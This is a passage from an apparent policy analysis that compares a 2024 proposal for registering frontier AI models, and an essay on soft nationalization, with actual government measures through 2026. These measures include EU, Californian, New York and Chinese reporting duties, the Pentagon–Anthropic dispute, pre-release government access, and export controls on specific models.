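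A company that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research would not have to register it. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals its weights. They tie registration to release because release exposes the model to far more people, and because earlier reports would be less reliable and would cover many experiments that never reach the public. They also think governments should eventually gain insight into models during development.

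The 2024 proposal's own comparisons with other industries support requiring registration earlier. American companies must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people and must register a pesticide before manufacturing it, and regulators review nuclear plants from the design stage. The proposal explains that in all these cases registration comes before the product can harm the public. If an unreleased model can also harm the public, the same principle would require registration before release.

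The compute threshold has a different problem, which is that it becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. In the report, the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight to nine months, a figure that combines an estimate for language models with one for computer vision. If that trend had continued for the 26 months from October 2024 to December 2026, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 7.4 to 9.5. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2024 would then need only 1.1 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. This is an extrapolation from older trends, and the real factor could be higher or lower.

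The largest developers might still have to register, because they keep using more compute. The registry would be more likely to miss smaller developers that reach the same capabilities later with less compute. McKernon and colleagues anticipated this and said governments would need to keep changing the thresholds, but they proposed no schedule or formula for doing so.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could reach models that a company has not released and would not need a rule for which versions count as the same model. It would do less about a small developer with a very capable model, which becomes more likely as compute requirements fall.

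### The Commerce Department's proposal

Convergence Analysis wrote in its review of 2024 that its advice had "directly informed" a reporting rule proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It also said the registry report had influenced American regulation through a formal consultation with the bureau.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced the proposal on 9 September, and the full text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. The finished registry report cites and criticises that text, so it cannot have shaped the proposal. The proposal took its thresholds and main questions from Biden's executive order of October 2023, and the bureau had already surveyed companies in January 2024.

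Convergence may have advised the bureau informally before September, but there seems to be no public record of it. If Convergence responded to the formal consultation, which ran until 11 October, its comments could have affected only a later version of the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished that November.

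The proposal was in some ways stricter than the registry. It covered very large computing clusters and any training run of more than 10^26 operations, including runs planned to start within six months. This would include models that never left the company, which the registry would miss. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter and then have 30 days to answer its questions. The answers would be confidential. After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed out that the bureau could keep collecting information indefinitely and change its questions over time, whereas its earlier studies of defence industries had typically been one-off surveys.

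McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers without telling the government much more, so they recommended two updates a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only one. The bureau estimated that the rule would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's work. This is a small burden for companies that can afford such training runs, so the objection to quarterly reports looks weak unless the bureau's estimate was far too low.

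Open models were another point of disagreement. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, asked the bureau to consider adjusting the requirements for open-source models to avoid holding them back. The registry report leans against such adjustments because a developer cannot withdraw a model once other people have copies.

### Claims of influence in Europe, and reception

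Convergence Analysis also claims that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes specific language from Convergence's recommendations. This is possible, since the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that feedback led to substantial changes. But Convergence did not identify that language, and Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* says that close to 1,000 stakeholders took part.

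Similar content would not confirm that Convergence influenced the Code either. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code comes with a form on which developers can record information that the AI Act already requires. The registry report notes that the Act requires a model's architecture and number of parameters, so both items could have reached the Code without Convergence's help. To confirm the claim, someone would need to compare Convergence's submission with successive drafts of the Code.

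The third claim is that the consultation report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 cited the registry report "numerous times". The Future Society, the non-profit that ran the expert part of the consultation, published a short summary that mentions neither Convergence nor model registries, though it does report support for clear thresholds for oversight. The claim is unconfirmed but may well be true, since more than 200 experts took part and a short summary would be unlikely to credit them individually.

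The report attracted much less discussion than the soft nationalization essay. McKernon and colleagues posted its summary and conclusion on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where nobody seems to have commented. The EA Forum post received 19 points. Few later scholarly works seem to cite the report.

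## Government policy since 2024 compared with the two publications

The Commerce Department's reporting rule, the closest the United States came to a model registry, never took effect. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security never finalized the rule that the order had called for. The bureau could perhaps have continued without the order, because the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industry and direct private production for national defence. But Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. No other federal requirement to register frontier models seems to have replaced the rule.

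### Duties that resemble the registry

Governments elsewhere, and two American states, now require some of what the registry report recommended.

| System | What it covers | When developers report | Who sees the information | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed registry | Models trained with 10^26 operations, or above one of three other thresholds | Before public release | Officials, though anyone can check whether a model has an entry | Fines of unspecified size |
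| EU AI Act | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it | The European Commission, which must publish a list of the models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to developers with revenue over $500 million | At or before release | The public, with some confidential reports to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
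| New York's RAISE Act, due to start on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, but serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's filing system | Public AI services that could sway opinion, whatever their size | Before launch | Regulators, who publish the names of services that pass | Warnings, suspension and penalties under other laws |

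The EU's notification duty is the closest match to the proposed registry. It starts at a tenth of the registry's main compute threshold, and a developer may have to notify the Commission while still training the model, which McKernon and colleagues decided not to require. The notification contains little information, and developers keep the detailed technical documents until the Commission asks for them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, evaluate their models and restrict a model's sale. Customers do not have to check that a developer has notified the Commission, so enforcement depends on EU officials, whereas the registry report proposed leaving it largely to the market.

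California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, rather than register models in a confidential database. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries partly cover the unreleased models that the proposed registry would miss. New York passed a stricter bill in 2025 and then amended it to follow California closely. The amended law also requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, which creates a register of companies more than of models. Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

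China's system has the broadest coverage and is in effect a form of licensing. Providers must submit a safety assessment, officials can test the service, and a provider can't lawfully offer it to the public without completing the process. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the process by the end of 2024. China's example is weak support for a developer's fear that registration will turn into licensing, because Chinese regulators wanted to control content from the start.

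None of these systems gives a government every disclosure the registry report lists, and the federal government has no comparable public system. It has instead intervened directly with particular companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This was an ordinary use of the mildest kind of lever. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the contract terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology taken from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.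 He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

According to press reports and Anthropic's public statement, Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on his terms. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Hegseth carried out only the first. Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

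Anthropic sued in two courts and received opposite rulings. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She also noted that officials were discussing the use of Anthropic's newest model in sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

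In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), two of the three judges thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not a supply-chain risk under the law. Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the government-wide ban was still unlawful, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

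### Control over releases in summer 2026

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute. The testing was voluntary and attracted little controversy. The government became more interested in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

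On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

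The access period lasts up to 30 days and comes before the release to trusted partners, so the general public could wait longer. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The government maintains that none of this is licensing. Section 3(c) rules out reading the framework as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president would need a statute to impose one anyway. Just Security warned against dismissing the order on that ground, since companies often join voluntary schemes for their own reasons.

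Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not easily tell which of them were foreigners. Officials said they were worried that the models' security restrictions would not hold. They and Anthropic agreed on new safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

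The legal basis was weak. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. But an analysis in the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the answers a model might give do not exist yet, and that the Commerce Department had said potential access alone does not count as an export. A control category covering the models themselves would have been more suitable. The Biden administration had written one for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

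OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. The geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor reported that OpenAI did not think this kind of access process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an account from CNBC's sources, who said that by then officials were also choosing who could use the most capable hacking models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked those partners themselves. The White House said that participation was voluntary, but the sources disagreed.

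### Licensing without public rules

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology policy expert at the liberal think tank, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, without a law behind it. He says no single step amounts to licensing, but the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI may have agreed freely to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Conner adds that Biden's order, which Trump had attacked as a burden on innovation, imposed much less.

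This complaint has come from the right as well as from Trump's opponents. By the end of June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had described the order as an involuntary preapproval system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more favourable. It argued that section 3(c) ruled out an FDA for AI, while the tests gave the government something a proper approval system would need.

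The system is only de facto because a developer that ignored the voluntary framework would break no published rule. Nobody knows whether the courts would uphold another use of export controls like the one in June. The system works because companies would rather cooperate than test that question in court.

By October the government still hadn't published its framework. *The Many Open Questions*, Conner's 2026 analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, listed basic questions this left open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy had asked for the text in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government agreed that month to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents, according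 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An index of the withheld material covers 30 records and 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026), while the framework itself is seven pages long.

The registry report recommended starting with public rules and a record of every qualifying model, and adding licensing only if it later proved necessary. The United States instead ended up with something like permission before release, with secret rules and no general record of frontier models.

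Unlike the registry, the American system lets officials examine a model themselves before its release, which may tell them much more about its dangers than a form filled in by the developer. It also selects models by what they can do, so it does not rely on a compute threshold that becomes outdated. But a developer cannot work out from a classified test whether its model is covered, and an outsider cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

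### Government shareholdings and the nationalization debate

As of December 2026, the US government does not appear to have taken a stake in any frontier AI developer. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which is a recent example of the minority stakes that Cheng and Katzke had listed without a recent precedent. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate its shares to a public wealth fund under one proposal, and that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further.

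A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each give a 5% stake to American sovereign funds. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a stake. A 5% stake would be smaller than the 10–25% in the essay and would apparently be meant to share profits. It would give the government little control unless it came with special voting rights.

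The Pentagon dispute brought the wider question of nationalization to public attention. Until then, according to the Cairo Review, most discussion of it had taken place in AI safety circles and classified policy work. Some of the debate has little to do with security. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially and turn them into democratically controlled national laboratories.

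If investors lose confidence in the AI companies, total nationalization could become easier for reasons Cheng and Katzke hardly consider in their forecast. They mentioned bailouts but thought economic stability mattered less to their argument than national security. A takeover in those circumstances would be a rescue, like most of the precedents in their essay, so some of their main objections to a takeover would not apply.

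### How well the forecast has held up

| American action | Closest lever in the essay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reported threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026 | Compulsory work on military AI | Only threatened |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | None | Mandatory, with the courts divided |
| Government access before release, June order | Early access to models for inspection | Voluntary |
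| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June to 1 July | Ban on categories of foreign customer | Mandatory |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | Government approval of customers | Voluntary in form, at the government's request |
| Official selection of early users, reported in July | Government approval of customers | Voluntary according to the White House, disputed by CNBC's sources |
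| Shareholdings in AI companies | Minority shareholding | Only proposed |

Most of these actions fit somewhere on the essay's list, but the list is so broad that this is weak evidence for the forecast. It is more informative that the list omits one of the harshest things the government did, which was to punish a company by excluding it from government business. Cheng and Katzke imagined officials drawing AI companies closer and didn't allow for a government trying to drive one away.

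One of their narrower claims was that control would increase step by step as concern about national security grew. Control has increased since early 2026, but 2025 began with deregulation, and the later steps were abrupt. The administration disclaimed any licensing power, forced two models off the market within ten days, then reversed itself within three weeks. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules, which is hard to reconcile with a measured escalation. Strong intervention also came in under two years, sooner than Cheng's guess of three to five might suggest. But his guess was about fear of superintelligence, and hacking prompted the intervention, so he could still prove right.

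National security was the official reason for nearly every measure, as the essay predicted. The main trigger in 2026 was a dangerous ability in an American company's product, so the biotech scenario fits better than the one about Chinese drones. But security may not be the whole explanation. Lin found that the Pentagon's broader measures were retaliation, while the appeals court accepted the security case for the narrower exclusion. The motive for the June export controls is also disputed. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the libertarian analyst Adam Thierer suggested that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and after the fact, but agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe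 releases. The forecast treats the state as pursuing security fairly rationally, whereas the events of 2026 look at least partly like a political feud.

The claim about ownership has proved more accurate. The government gained influence over releases and customers without owning any of the developers, much as Cheng had argued it could. Total nationalization remains a last resort, but the government may take smaller shareholdings sooner, since Trump and Altman were discussing them within weeks of the first serious controls.

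Cheng and Katzke's boldest claim was that the United States would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China. Read literally, the claim still holds. The government delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by 12 days and kept Fable 5 off the market for 19, but there is no sign that it limited what either company could train. The cut from 90 days of early access to 30 also suggests that officials were reluctant to hold companies back. Stratfor nevertheless thought the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Delays of a few weeks probably do little to slow research, though they matter more if developers release new models every few months. Longer delays would reduce the revenue that funds the next training run.
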